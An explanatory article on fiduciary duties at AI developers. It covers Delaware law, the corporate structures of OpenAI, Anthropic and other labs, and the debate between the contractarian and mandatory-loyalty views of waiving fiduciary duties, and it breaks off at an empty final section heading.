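# Fiduciary duties and conflicts of interest at AI developers

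## What fiduciary duties are and who owes them at an AI developer

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for another's benefit. People owe it when they hold power over someone else's affairs, such as a trustee managing an inheritance, a lawyer handling a client's money, or the directors and senior officers of a company. In a company, fiduciary duties limit what directors and officers may do with investors' money. At companies that build advanced AI, these duties have drawn attention from people well outside corporate law, because some developers state that they work for the benefit of humanity, and OpenAI and Anthropic have put that purpose into their founding documents. Both are Delaware companies, so Delaware law determines most of what their directors owe and to whom.

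Suppose the board of an AI developer meets two weeks before the release of a new model. The finance team expects the model to earn $2 billion in its first quarter. The safety function (the staff, officers and committees who judge whether a model is safe to train, use or release) has just found that the model gives real help to people breaking into hospital networks, and that the safeguards against this fail about one time in twenty. A fix would take three months, and a competitor may launch first. The directors have to pick a release date. Whether they must serve the shareholders, who would lose revenue from a delay, the hospitals, or the purpose in the company's charter depends largely on the company's legal form. A court would seldom overrule the directors, whichever date they picked.

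### Loyalty, care and good faith

The duty of loyalty is the duty to put the company's interests ahead of one's own. A director who owns a large stake in the competitor has a loyalty problem when she votes to delay the hospital model, and so does a chief executive who votes to launch because a personal bonus depends on the date. The classic American statement of the duty comes from Meinhard v. Salmon, a 1928 New York partnership case retold in *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026). Meinhard and Salmon had put money and effort into leasing and developing a property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and he took it for himself without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had broken his duty because the opportunity came out of the shared venture and he should have disclosed it. Judge Cardozo wrote that a fiduciary owes "the punctilio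 of an honor the most sensitive", meaning a strict and exact standard.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and decide with reasonable attention. Delaware courts find a breach only where there was gross negligence, which is much more serious than a mistake. The best-known example is Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union. They had approved the sale of their company in 1980 after a two-hour meeting, without seeing written terms or a valuation study. Directors who never opened the report on the hospital model would risk a similar ruling, but they would probably not be in breach if they read it, questioned the staff who wrote it and still decided to launch.

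Acting in good faith means honestly trying to serve the company within the law. The Delaware Supreme Court held in Stone v. Ritter (2006) that good faith is part of the duty of loyalty, not a separate duty. Directors breach it when they deliberately fail to act when they know they should, for example by failing to set up any system for reporting serious legal risks to the board, or by ignoring warnings from such a system. They also breach it by knowingly having the company break the law, even if doing so is profitable.

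Senior officers owe the same duties as directors. Ordinary employees, including most safety researchers, owe their employer a narrower duty of loyalty as its agents and owe the public no fiduciary duty.

Courts enforce these duties leniently under a doctrine called the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues over the hospital model has to rebut that presumption before a judge will consider whether the launch date was sensible. She might show that most of the directors stood to gain personally from an early launch, or that they decided without looking at the evidence. The directors would then have to prove that the decision was fair to the company. Otherwise, she normally loses. The rule applies equally to decisions to launch and decisions to delay.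 Much of the practical pressure on directors therefore comes from whoever can replace them and from what they believe the law requires.

### Default rules, waiver and exculpation

Some fiduciary rules are defaults, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, while others are mandatory and apply regardless of any agreement. The people setting up a company can loosen a default rule in two ways that are easy to confuse.

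A waiver removes a duty in advance, so that the conduct is no longer a breach, while exculpation leaves the duty in place and removes only liability for damages. Suppose the company's founding documents exculpate directors for carelessness, and the board approves the launch of the hospital model without reading the safety report. The directors have still breached their duty of care. A court could order them to stop if someone sued in time, and shareholders could cite the breach when voting them out, but no director would owe damages. If the documents had waived the duty of care instead, there would be no breach for a court to stop. Delaware gives LLCs far more room than corporations to use either device.

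### Four legal forms

A charity or nonprofit corporation has no owners. Its board usually chooses its own successors (some nonprofits have voting members instead), and nobody may take the profits out. OpenAI began this way in 2015. Under its certificate of incorporation, quoted by Latsonas, the company "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Nonprofit directors owe the usual duties of care and loyalty, but to the charity's purposes, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains. If the purpose is safe AI, a board that holds back the hospital model is doing its job, and the lost revenue matters only so far as the charity needs the money for its work. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue. Latsonas compares this to a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a threatened library.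 She may not keep the donations, but neither the donors nor the library's readers can sue her over how she spends them. Enforcement therefore depends largely on public officials, and Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, doubts that state attorneys general still have the resources or the political will for it.

A limited liability company, or LLC, is governed mainly by an operating agreement, a private contract among its owners, who are called members. The agreement sets out who manages the company. If the agreement doesn't specify this, Delaware law gives control to the members in proportion to their share of the profits. Managers owe fiduciary duties to the LLC and its members unless the agreement provides otherwise. Members can sue for themselves or on the company's behalf, but outsiders generally cannot. OpenAI made unusual use of this flexibility.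 The for-profit subsidiary it set up in 2019 began as a limited partnership, a similar legal form, and later became an LLC. Frazier quotes its operating agreement as saying that the company's duty to the mission and to the principles of OpenAI's Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, stressed in 2025 that OpenAI created this duty by contract. Investors who signed the agreement accepted that the managers might shelve a lucrative model, and would have had little basis to sue if they did.

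In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and other officers. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Shareholders can sue over their own injuries or bring a derivative suit, in which they press the corporation's claim and any money recovered goes to the corporation. Many directors believe these duties require them to choose the most profitable option every time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who regard that belief as a misreading of the law that pushes companies toward profit even when no shareholder is pressing them. The business judgment rule would protect the directors in the hospital case if they delayed the model and cited the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. Their legal position is weaker if they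 admit that shareholders will never benefit. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware judge held that because the controllers of Craigslist had chosen a for-profit corporation, they could not defend a measure against a minority shareholder by disclaiming any aim of raising the company's value for its stockholders. The duty constrains directors most when the company is for sale. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

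A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. They need not put any of the three first. Shareholders elect the directors, unless the charter gives some of the seats to a special class of stock, as the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic both do. Latsonas notes that the Delaware courts have not yet defined a proper balance. The business judgment rule also applies to this balancing, so a PBC board could delay the hospital model or release it and defend either choice.

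Delaware's statute lets stockholders sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.1 trillion, based on its offer price of $83 a share. Two percent of that would be about $22 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, which is roughly 24,000 shares at that price. The hospitals would have no claim under the statute unless they owned stock, however badly the model affected them.

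Opinion is divided on the public benefit corporation (PBC). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports scholars' doubts that anyone could hold PBC directors to account for betraying the people the form is meant to protect. It also reports the view that the form is nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already lets an ordinary board consider outsiders' interests. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia (itself a PBC), told Latsonas that the form can slide into "greenwashing completely". The Twitter case is an argument for the form, since a PBC board facing that offer could have weighed something besides the price. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it values the "legal latitude" to weigh outside harms when it decides whether to deploy a system, but concedes that the form does not make directors directly accountable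 to the public.

### Who controls the main developers

The six developers in the table use three of these forms or close variants of them. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows describe arrangements in the second half of 2026, while the Alphabet, Meta and Mistral rows describe those in place at the start of that year.

| Developer | Legal form | State or country | Who controls the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
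| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation); not listed | Delaware | The Foundation's board, which appoints all the directors and can remove them |
| Anthropic | PBC; listed on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 | Delaware | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors, subject to a limit on the fourth; the co-founders' votes decide the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Delaware (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes |
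| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation listed since June 2026 | Texas (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, through SpaceX shares that carry extra votes |
| Mistral | Private simplified joint-stock company (*société par actions simplifiée*) | France | Founders and investors, under the company's articles; the full split of votes is not public |

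xAI has moved the furthest. It started in 2023 as a Nevada PBC, gave up that status the following year, and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX then raised $75 billion when it went public in June, a record that Anthropic broke in November with $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI may follow. In July it added the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY to its boards, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported, with a listing possible in 2027.

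Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French company form with no exact American equivalent. French law leaves such a company largely free to design its own management in its articles, and in this respect it is closer to an LLC than to a Delaware corporation. It must have a president but does not need a board of directors.

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold shares with more votes than the public's, so an outside shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue but cannot realistically replace the board. As Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic has borrowed from this model. A single share, which its seven co-founders hold through an LLC, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Unlike those companies,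 Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and whose own special share elects the majority of the board. However, the Trust can appoint or remove the fourth of its directors only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

OpenAI's nonprofit also holds its power over the company through a special class of stock. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the agreement that let OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring go ahead, gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. Accounts differ on whether the nonprofit alone can remove directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, presented the removal power as exclusive to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI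 restructure*, while Not For Private Gain calls it non-exclusive. In any case, there is little separation between the two boards, since all but one of the eight Foundation directors listed in OpenAI's *Our structure* also served on the company's board after the restructuring.

### A fiduciary duty to humanity

None of the four forms provides for humanity as a beneficiary. Yet OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and the agreement with the California Attorney General requires the restructured company to publish it.

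The sentence is odd to a lawyer because a fiduciary duty is ordinarily owed to an identifiable person, who can check on the fiduciary, agree to an exception, or go to court. Meinhard could name the man who had wronged him, the lease, and the share he had lost. Humanity cannot check, agree, or sue. Nobody has authority to hire a lawyer on its behalf, and an individual who sued as a member of humanity would lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, much like the library's readers in Latsonas's story.

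Its members also want different things. A patient in a hospital that hackers might shut down would prefer the three-month delay, while a patient waiting for a drug the model might help discover could well prefer the launch. A duty to both patients gives directors little guidance on which date to choose. Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty this broad "can constrain, discipline, or bind at all."

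The sentence makes more sense under charity law, the setting OpenAI wrote it for. Charity law has long recognized duties to a purpose, and it lets the attorney general sue on the public's behalf to enforce them. The Charter also had contractual support, because investors had signed the old operating agreement, which ranked the Charter's principles above profit. A PBC's directors, by default, must instead strike the balance set out in the statute. Not For Private Gain objected to the restructuring plan in 2025 partly because this default would not require directors to put the mission ahead of investors. The attorneys general then obtained that priority for decisions about safety and security.

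Latsonas thinks that Delaware's attorney general could, in principle, sue if OpenAI abandoned its stated duty, and that shareholders could bring a derivative suit if directors neglected the public benefit. Jennings, the attorney general, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But she decides whether her office sues, and no member of the public can compel it to.

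## The view that fiduciary duties are contract terms the parties may rewrite

OpenAI's early investors signed an agreement that ranked the company's mission above their profit. That is consistent with the contractarian model, which many lawyers and economists hold. It is the theory that a company is a set of bargains and that fiduciary duties are terms the parties would have agreed to. If they are right, the parties can write different terms, and a developer that wants its managers to put safety before revenue needs only investors who will accept that. Sitkoff (2024), a Harvard law professor, explains that "contractarian" here refers to the economic theory of contract and to the voluntary nature of the relationship. The model can therefore cover a trustee who never signed anything with the beneficiaries.

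This view has greatly influenced how American lawyers learn corporate law. Rock (2023), who began teaching the subject in 1989, recalls learning to think about it through a framework drawn from the articles of Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor at the University of Chicago.

### The company as a set of bargains

Much of the economics behind the model comes from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They treated the company as a legal fiction with no interests of its own, standing for a set of contracts among the people who supply money, labor and materials and the people who buy the product. *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition* traces this unusual definition partly to American politics in the early 1970s and describes how the two economists later used it in the public debate over regulating corporations.

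Jensen and Meckling start with a founder who owns a whole firm and then sells part of it. While she owns everything, spending $1 million of the firm's money on a private jet costs her $1 million. Once she has sold 40% of the shares, the same jet costs her $600,000 and the new shareholders bear the rest, so she has more reason to buy it. Jensen and Meckling call the losses from this kind of conflict "agency costs". These include what investors spend on watching the managers, what managers spend on making their promises believable (by paying for an outside audit, say), and any loss that remains.

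Investors expect the founder to be extravagant and offer less for the shares, so she pays for that expected extravagance when she sells. She therefore gains by accepting any restraint that costs her less than the discount it removes. A duty of loyalty is one such restraint, so on this account she would offer it even if no law required her to.

### Why loyalty replaces detailed terms

In practice, nobody could write a contract that spells out all the restraints on the founder of an AI developer. It would have to list the models she might build over the next ten years, the hazards that tests might reveal in each, and the right response to each hazard. The investors are also paying for her judgment because they don't know how to build these models themselves.

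*Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (Easterbrook and Fischel 1993; published in translation by a Peruvian law journal as *Contrato y obligación fiduciaria*) starts from this difficulty. Someone who wants a good return on an investment, or a win in court, often doesn't know how an expert should get it. She can't measure the expert's effort directly, and the result is a poor guide to it. An AI model may sell badly because the managers were lazy or because a rival released a better one. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that when the work is also long and complex, detailed instructions would be absurd, so the expert instead promises loyalty to the goal and care in pursuing it.

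A court then has to decide what those broad promises require in a case nobody foresaw. On this view, it should ask what the parties would have agreed to if they had been fully informed and able to bargain at no cost. Lawyers call this imagined agreement the hypothetical bargain. Easterbrook and Fischel took the idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1960 about how law can help people reach the results they would have bargained for.

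Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer learns through her job that a data center is for sale cheaply, and buys it for herself. No written term in her contract forbids this. If she had asked investors for the right to do it when they were putting in their money, they would probably have reduced what they paid by more than the right was worth to her, because the company needed the data center and she would have been using its information against it. She would then have dropped the request, so the court treats the purchase as a breach.

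The same reasoning is less helpful to safety when a company's documents don't specify what directors should pursue. Investors presumably want the firm to be worth as much as possible, and *Other People's Money* considers a rule based on that presumption, which would require directors to do what they judge will maximize the value of the whole firm. The rule could come with a strong business judgment rule, since judges can rarely tell whether directors meant a decision to raise the firm's value. Directors would then have plenty of freedom in practice, but their duty would still be to maximize the firm's value. Investors and founders who want a different duty would have to write it into the company's documents.

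Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that a fiduciary relationship is a contract in which specifying and monitoring the work is unusually expensive. In their view, the duties have no special moral standing, and courts should enforce them like any other promise. Critics object that trust and unequal bargaining power distinguish these duties from ordinary promises, and *Competing Visions of the Corporation and Fiduciary Obligation* denies that private contracts can account for them.

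Easterbrook and Fischel's best evidence is how much fiduciary duties vary. Corporate managers owe shareholders a strong duty of loyalty but only a weak duty of care, and they owe no such loyalty to bondholders or employees. A bank may lend to its borrower's direct competitor. If fiduciary law only enforced honesty, one would expect it to be much the same everywhere. They explain the differences by the cost of writing contract terms. A bondholder can specify an interest rate and a repayment date, and an employee can specify a wage, but a shareholder is entitled only to whatever is left over and so has little to specify.

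### Why parties who want other terms should get them

If the duty of loyalty stands in for terms the parties never wrote, the terms they did write should prevail over it, which makes the duty a default rule. In a passage that Laby quotes, Larry Ribstein, one of the model's firmest defenders, defined fiduciary duties as "a type of contract term that applies, in the absence of a contrary agreement".

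Easterbrook and Fischel point out that the law often treats fiduciary duties this way already. A person setting up a trust can authorize the trustee to compete with the trust. Partners can agree that each may run a rival business, a board can let an executive take up an opportunity that belonged to the company, and a client can knowingly hire a lawyer who has a conflict of interest.

Easterbrook and Fischel also argue that forcing protection on people who don't want it usually hurts them. Suppose a court ruled that stockbrokers could recommend only shares they had researched personally, and that their firms could not trade for themselves. The customer who brought the case would benefit. But brokerage firms would then separate advice from trading or raise their commissions, and customers who preferred the old service would spend time on phone calls and forms to get it back. Easterbrook and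 Fischel compare this to requiring every apartment to have three bedrooms, which would make tenants who needed only one pay for space they didn't want.

The pair acknowledge that statutes that forbid waiver are harder to fit into the theory. ERISA, the American law on employee pension and benefit plans, requires those who run a plan to act exclusively for its members, whatever the plan's documents provide. They answer that the same law lets employers appoint their own staff to run the plan, a conflict of interest that trust law would not ordinarily tolerate, so bargaining still determines much of the outcome. This shows that ERISA left room for private agreement, but it doesn't explain why Congress made the central duty compulsory.

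Easterbrook and Fischel had already applied their reasoning to a company's purpose in *The Corporate Contract* (1989). They argued that if the New York Times was set up to publish a newspaper first and make a profit second, no shareholder should be able to object, because the original investors consented and later ones bought shares at a price that reflected the weaker commitment to profit. An AI developer that puts safety first could make the same argument.

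### What a safety term would cost

Suppose a developer would be worth $1 billion if its managers released every model as soon as doing so was profitable. Before selling any shares, the founders add a waiver that lets managers delay a release for safety and states that such a delay breaches no duty to investors.

Everyone thinks there is a 20% chance of a delay that would cost $50 million. The expected cost is therefore $10 million, and investors value the firm at $990 million.

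An investor who buys a tenth of the firm pays $99 million instead of $100 million. If there is no delay, her stake is worth $100 million and she gains $1 million. If there is a delay, it is worth $95 million and she loses $4 million. The gain is four times as likely as the loss and a quarter of its size, so on average she breaks even. If she wanted a slightly bigger discount for bearing the risk, she could have asked for one. She has no good complaint if the delay comes, because she bought at a price that allowed for it.

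No investor is wronged, because the founders bear the cost. They received $1 million less for the tenth they sold, and the nine-tenths they kept is worth $9 million less. Presumably they think the freedom to be careful is worth $10 million.

The result changes if the founders don't tell the investor their plans. She then pays $100 million for a stake worth $99 million on average, so $1 million moves from her to them without her agreement. A fiduciary duty to put her profit first would protect her from this, which is why contractarians want a default rule as well as the freedom to change it.

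A safety term can also raise the firm's price. If the freedom to delay removed a 3% chance of a $500 million legal bill, it would save $15 million on average. The firm would then be worth $1.005 billion with the term, so a purely selfish investor would want it included.

### Settling the terms before outside money arrives

In this example, it matters that the founders adopted the waiver before selling shares. At that point only they had a claim on the profits, and they could give up as much of it as they liked. If they had sold shares at the full price and added the waiver a year later, they would have shifted part of its cost onto people who had paid for shares without it. According to Easterbrook and Fischel, the law reflects this difference. A trustee's duties are especially hard to loosen once the trust exists, and later changes to corporate managers' duties generally have to be reasonable.

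For a developer worried about commercial pressure, the most useful part of the contractarian view is that founders who still control the company can free its managers from investors' claims to maximum profit without waiting for a legislature or regulator. The founders can then look for investors who will accept those terms. OpenAI did something close to this in 2019.

Anthropic's arrangement is more elaborate. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes it from the perspective of outside lawyers who helped design and draft it. Anthropic's founders believed that safety and commercial success go together, and they wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety while still earning profits for investors. No standard legal form offered quite that, so the lawyers began with a public benefit corporation and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which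 has power over the board.

The terms also protected investors. A large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call a failsafe. The required majority would increase as the company gained experience with the Trust and its technology became more powerful. Groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company for long enough could enforce the trust agreement. The trustees could request information, but Anthropic could withhold it to keep customers' secrets or to avoid costs that clearly exceeded the benefit.

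These terms fit the contractarian picture, in which founders and investors design their own rules and divide control in unusual ways. No court would have arrived at them by imagining what the parties would have agreed to. Morley and colleagues call the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment", which seems fair, since the investors agreed to share control but kept a way to take it back.

That last feature should make people whose main concern is safety uneasy, because parties who are free to put safety first are usually free to change their minds. In 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced the structure that its first investors had accepted. A contractarian need not see a revision as a failure if the parties agreed to it.

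### Four conditions

The conclusion that nobody is wronged depends on four conditions:

- The parties understand the terms.
- The price adjusts to reflect them.
- Everyone affected by the bargain as a party has a real option to refuse.
- The costs fall on the parties.

The investor in the example knew the chance of a delay and its cost. Actual investors know much less than managers do about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. *Motivation, Information, Negotiation* argues that spending more on research can't close all of this gap, because one side cannot observe some of the facts or could not prove them to a court. For example, managers behind schedule might call an ordinary delay a safety measure, and investors would struggle to show otherwise. For this reason, the paper favors strict duties of disclosure like those that insurance customers owe their insurers. A well-drafted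 safety term would therefore leave managers with a duty to be honest about why they were delaying.

Easterbrook and Fischel argued in *The Corporate Contract* that small investors don't have to study a company's terms, because professional traders do and their trades set the price for everyone. This is plausible for a listed company but hard to verify. The safety term in the example changes the firm's value by only 1%, and share prices often move more than that in a day for unrelated reasons, so the term's effect would be hard to pick out even if traders had priced it perfectly.

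A venture capital fund that dislikes a developer's terms can invest elsewhere. Someone who already owns shares when the majority changes the terms is in a weaker position, particularly if the company is private and buyers are hard to find. Employees paid partly in shares may have to give some up if they leave. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that consent has limits. They count guardianship as a fiduciary relationship, and a child cannot release a guardian from his duties. Any change to those duties needs a court's approval.

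*The Corporate Contract* also limits its claim to bargains in which the parties bear all the costs and receive all the gains. Suppose the founders had offered investors the reverse term, allowing managers to release a model despite a warning that it could help people break into hospital networks. Investors might well have paid more for their shares. The harm to the hospitals would be an externality, a cost to people outside the bargain, and the share price would reflect it only to the extent that investors expected the company to have to pay for it.

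## The view that some loyalty cannot be bargained away

Many judges and legal scholars think that people who control someone else's money owe a minimum of loyalty that no contract can remove. They accept that parties can adjust the details, for example by letting a manager keep a particular outside business, but they reject the contractarian view that fiduciary duties are ordinary contract terms. *Trusting Trustees* (Leslie 2005) lists several of these critics, including Deborah DeMott, who argued in 1988 that fiduciary duties have a mandatory core. Much of the dispute concerns consent. Both sides agree that an investor should know what she is giving up, but the critics doubt that people who sign broad waivers usually do.

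### The hotel lease

The classic statement of the critics' view is Judge Cardozo's opinion in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), the New York lease case. The Court of Appeals of New York decided it by four votes to three, and many of the arguments in the later debate already appear in the two opinions.

Salmon leased the Hotel Bristol, on Fifth Avenue, for twenty years from 1902. Under a written agreement, Meinhard, a woolen merchant, paid half the cost of converting and running the building. He received 40% of the profits for the first five years and 50% after that, and Salmon alone managed the building. With less than four months left on the lease, Salmon secretly took a new one through a company he controlled. The new lease covered a much larger site, could run for up to eighty years, and called for a new $3 million building.

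Judge Andrews, dissenting, read the 1902 agreement as a deal about one lease with a fixed end date. Salmon had kept his side of it, so in Andrews's view he owed Meinhard nothing more. A contractarian might well argue the same way.

Cardozo thought the agreement didn't settle the matter, because Meinhard was relying on Salmon, as manager, to mention anything important. He accepted that Salmon had probably acted in good faith, and that Meinhard had already been very well paid for a venture to which he gave no time or labor, but neither point changed the outcome. The court awarded Meinhard half of the new lease, adjusted by one share so that Salmon kept control.

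Cardozo also defended the courts' strictness about loyalty. He believed that fiduciaries' conduct had stayed above ordinary business standards only because judges had long refused to weaken the rule through the "disintegrating erosion" of particular exceptions.

Meinhard v. Salmon is limited as an authority against waiver because the 1902 agreement contained no waiver, so the court didn't have to decide whether to enforce one. Cardozo suggested that Salmon could have told Meinhard about the offer and then competed with him for it, but did not decide whether Salmon could have kept the lease if he won. A contractarian can also accept the result by arguing that Meinhard would have insisted on disclosure if the subject had come up in 1902.

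### What valid consent requires

In "Fiduciary Duties as Default Rules" (1995), Tamar Frankel, a law professor at Boston University, argued that parties could waive fiduciary duties by agreement, but only under demanding conditions. Entrustors, her term for people who hand power to a fiduciary, normally rely on him instead of checking his work. To bargain with him over his duties, they have to stop relying on him and look after their own interests.

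A fiduciary who asks beneficiaries to relax his duty of loyalty must warn them that they can no longer depend on him in deciding whether to agree. They must be able to decide independently, and he must give them full information about the proposed bargain. Their consent must be clear and specific, and the bargain must be fair and reasonable.

Under Frankel's conditions, the chief executive who wanted the cheap data center for herself could tell the board about the site, its price and her plans for it, and ask independent directors to approve the purchase on fair terms. She could not rely alone on a clause in the founding documents that lets managers take any opportunity they like. Laby quotes Frankel's view that courts should not enforce "sweeping waivers of fiduciary duties" that could undermine a relationship built on trust.

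The entry on fiduciary duties in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law* gives an economic reason for protecting this reliance. When courts enforce the duties, entrustors spend less on guarding against abuse, and taxpayers bear some of the cost instead. Fiduciaries benefit too, because the law backs their reputation for honesty and helps them find clients. A manager who hides a waiver in a contract can still benefit from that reputation without accepting the duty that supports it.

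Contractarians can accept most of Frankel's conditions, since they also want consent to be informed. The fairness requirement is harder for them to accept because it lets a judge reject a bargain that informed adults have made. The hostility to general waivers is also harder for them to accept, because an investor might knowingly prefer to pay a lower price and have no duty of loyalty rather than approve each conflict separately.

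### Abuses that nobody can list in advance

Critics oppose general waivers partly because people can foresee so little. Leo Strine and Travis Laster had spent more than twenty years between them as Delaware judges deciding disputes about LLCs, partnerships and similar businesses. In *The siren song of unlimited contractual freedom*, they point to the experts who rewrote Delaware's corporation statute in the 1960s. Those experts kept fiduciary duties instead of trying to draft rules that settled every conflict between managers and investors, because fixed rules could not be both fair and efficient across all the situations that companies face. Strine and Laster doubt that the lawyers drafting one company's agreement will do better.

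Easterbrook and Fischel also start from the premise that no contract can be complete, and conclude that courts should fill the gaps unless the parties choose otherwise. The critics reply that a general waiver leaves the gaps open. An investor who signs one gives up protection against whatever the manager later thinks of, including schemes that neither of them could have described at the time. It is hard to see how she could work out the right discount for that risk.

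A contractarian would answer that investors often accept unknown risks. They can ask for a lower price, spread their money across many companies, or avoid managers they don't trust. This is a fair answer for a fund with a hundred investments, but it is less convincing for an employee with most of her savings in one company.

For an AI developer, it matters a great deal how much of the duty of loyalty a clause waives. If a clause lets managers delay a model for safety, investors know roughly what they are giving up. A clause that removes the duty altogether would also let the chief executive sell the company overpriced chips from a business she owns. A developer can ask investors to accept safety delays without asking them to allow this kind of self-dealing.

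### Long agreements that few investors negotiate

Even when investors could understand a waiver, they may not have read it or had any chance to change it. Strine and Laster focus on businesses that raise money from many investors. In the cases they know, the managers' lawyers almost always wrote the agreement, and investors could only accept or reject it. The agreements are typically more than 90 pages long, with long definitions and clauses that override other clauses. Drafters also change familiar wording after each court decision, so an earlier ruling may not help someone interpret the next agreement.

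A typical waiver begins by removing every duty that the agreement doesn't expressly impose. It protects the general partner, the firm that runs the partnership, and its affiliates and directors. Another clause deals with conflicts of interest. Suppose the general partner sells its own pipeline to the partnership. Under ordinary corporate principles, it would have to prove that the deal was fair. Under many of these agreements, approval by the general partner's own independent directors is enough. Strine and Laster point out that those directors already owe a duty to the seller.

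The result can be harsh for investors. In Norton v. K-Sea (2013), an investor alleged facts suggesting that a general partner had used its position to extract excessive compensation. The Delaware Supreme Court still rejected the claim because the general partner had followed the procedure in the agreement. Managers sometimes suffer too, because some agreements remove all duties in one clause but refer to gross negligence in another, which lets investors argue that a duty of care survived.

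In *Contractual freedom under Delaware alternative entity law*, Mohsen Manesh, a law professor then at the University of Oregon, studied the operating agreements of all 85 publicly traded Delaware limited partnerships and LLCs that existed in June 2011. He measured how many agreements removed managers' fiduciary duties or their liability for breaking them. He also looked for the substitutes that contractarians had proposed, such as compulsory cash payouts, a fixed date for winding up the business, and managers with a real ownership stake.

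Of the 85 firms, 75 (88%) had either waived the duties or eliminated liability for breaching them. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Contractual Freedom under Delaware Alternative Entity Law*, 42 removed the duties and 33 removed only the liability. Only two of the other ten clearly kept full fiduciary duties. Manesh found that most of the substitutes were missing or did little to limit what managers could do.

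Manesh's *What is the Practical Importance of Default Rules* cites a 2009 study that found terms removing liability for carelessness at all but one of the Fortune 100 corporations. The terms at the partnerships and LLCs went further and covered loyalty too.

Manesh's figures are strong evidence that promoters use their freedom when they sell to the public, but they don't show that investors overpaid. Most of the firms were energy businesses, which had chosen these forms for tax reasons. The study also did not cover private firms, where investors might bargain harder.

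There is some evidence that weaker fiduciary protection affected how the market assessed risk. Strine and Laster cite research by Brent Horton, who reported that the credit rating agency Moody's treated 26 listed partnerships as riskier than comparable corporations because their agreements could weaken that protection. Credit ratings mainly serve lenders, though, so this is only indirect evidence about the price ordinary investors paid. Rohr writes in *Freedom of Contract and the Publicly Traded Uncorporation* that individuals put hundreds of billions of dollars into listed companies that had opted out of traditional fiduciary duties. This could mean that investors found the terms acceptable, as a contractarian might argue, or that few people looked at them, as a critic might.

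Myron Steele, then Chief Justice of Delaware, made the contractarian case for parties who do negotiate. He argued that sophisticated people who choose an LLC want judges to apply their contract, and that fiduciary duties should not apply to them even by default. He would have kept default duties for firms with passive investors. Manesh thinks that exception would protect few such investors, because promoters exclude the duties in the contract.

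Studies of private LLCs give the contractarians more support, although their results are mixed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor Rights in Non-Listed LLCs* (2016) describes 289 Delaware agreements that parent companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Where the parties changed a default rule, they substituted equivalent protections. Because the parent companies were large enough to file with the regulator, many of the members probably had good lawyers. Molk (2021) examined 283 private LLCs in Delaware and New York and found that many agreements cut owners' protections and many added protections the law doesn't require. He found little evidence that the parties had used their freedom to design systematically more efficient protections.

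Under Strine and Laster's proposal, managers would owe damages for carelessness only if the agreement provided for them. Managers would still owe a duty of loyalty, which publicly traded firms could not waive. The two judges suggest that barring waivers might also be wise for private firms with many different investors. Such investors include pension funds, so a bad term can also hurt people who depend on those funds for their retirement.

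### A duty that works without a lawsuit

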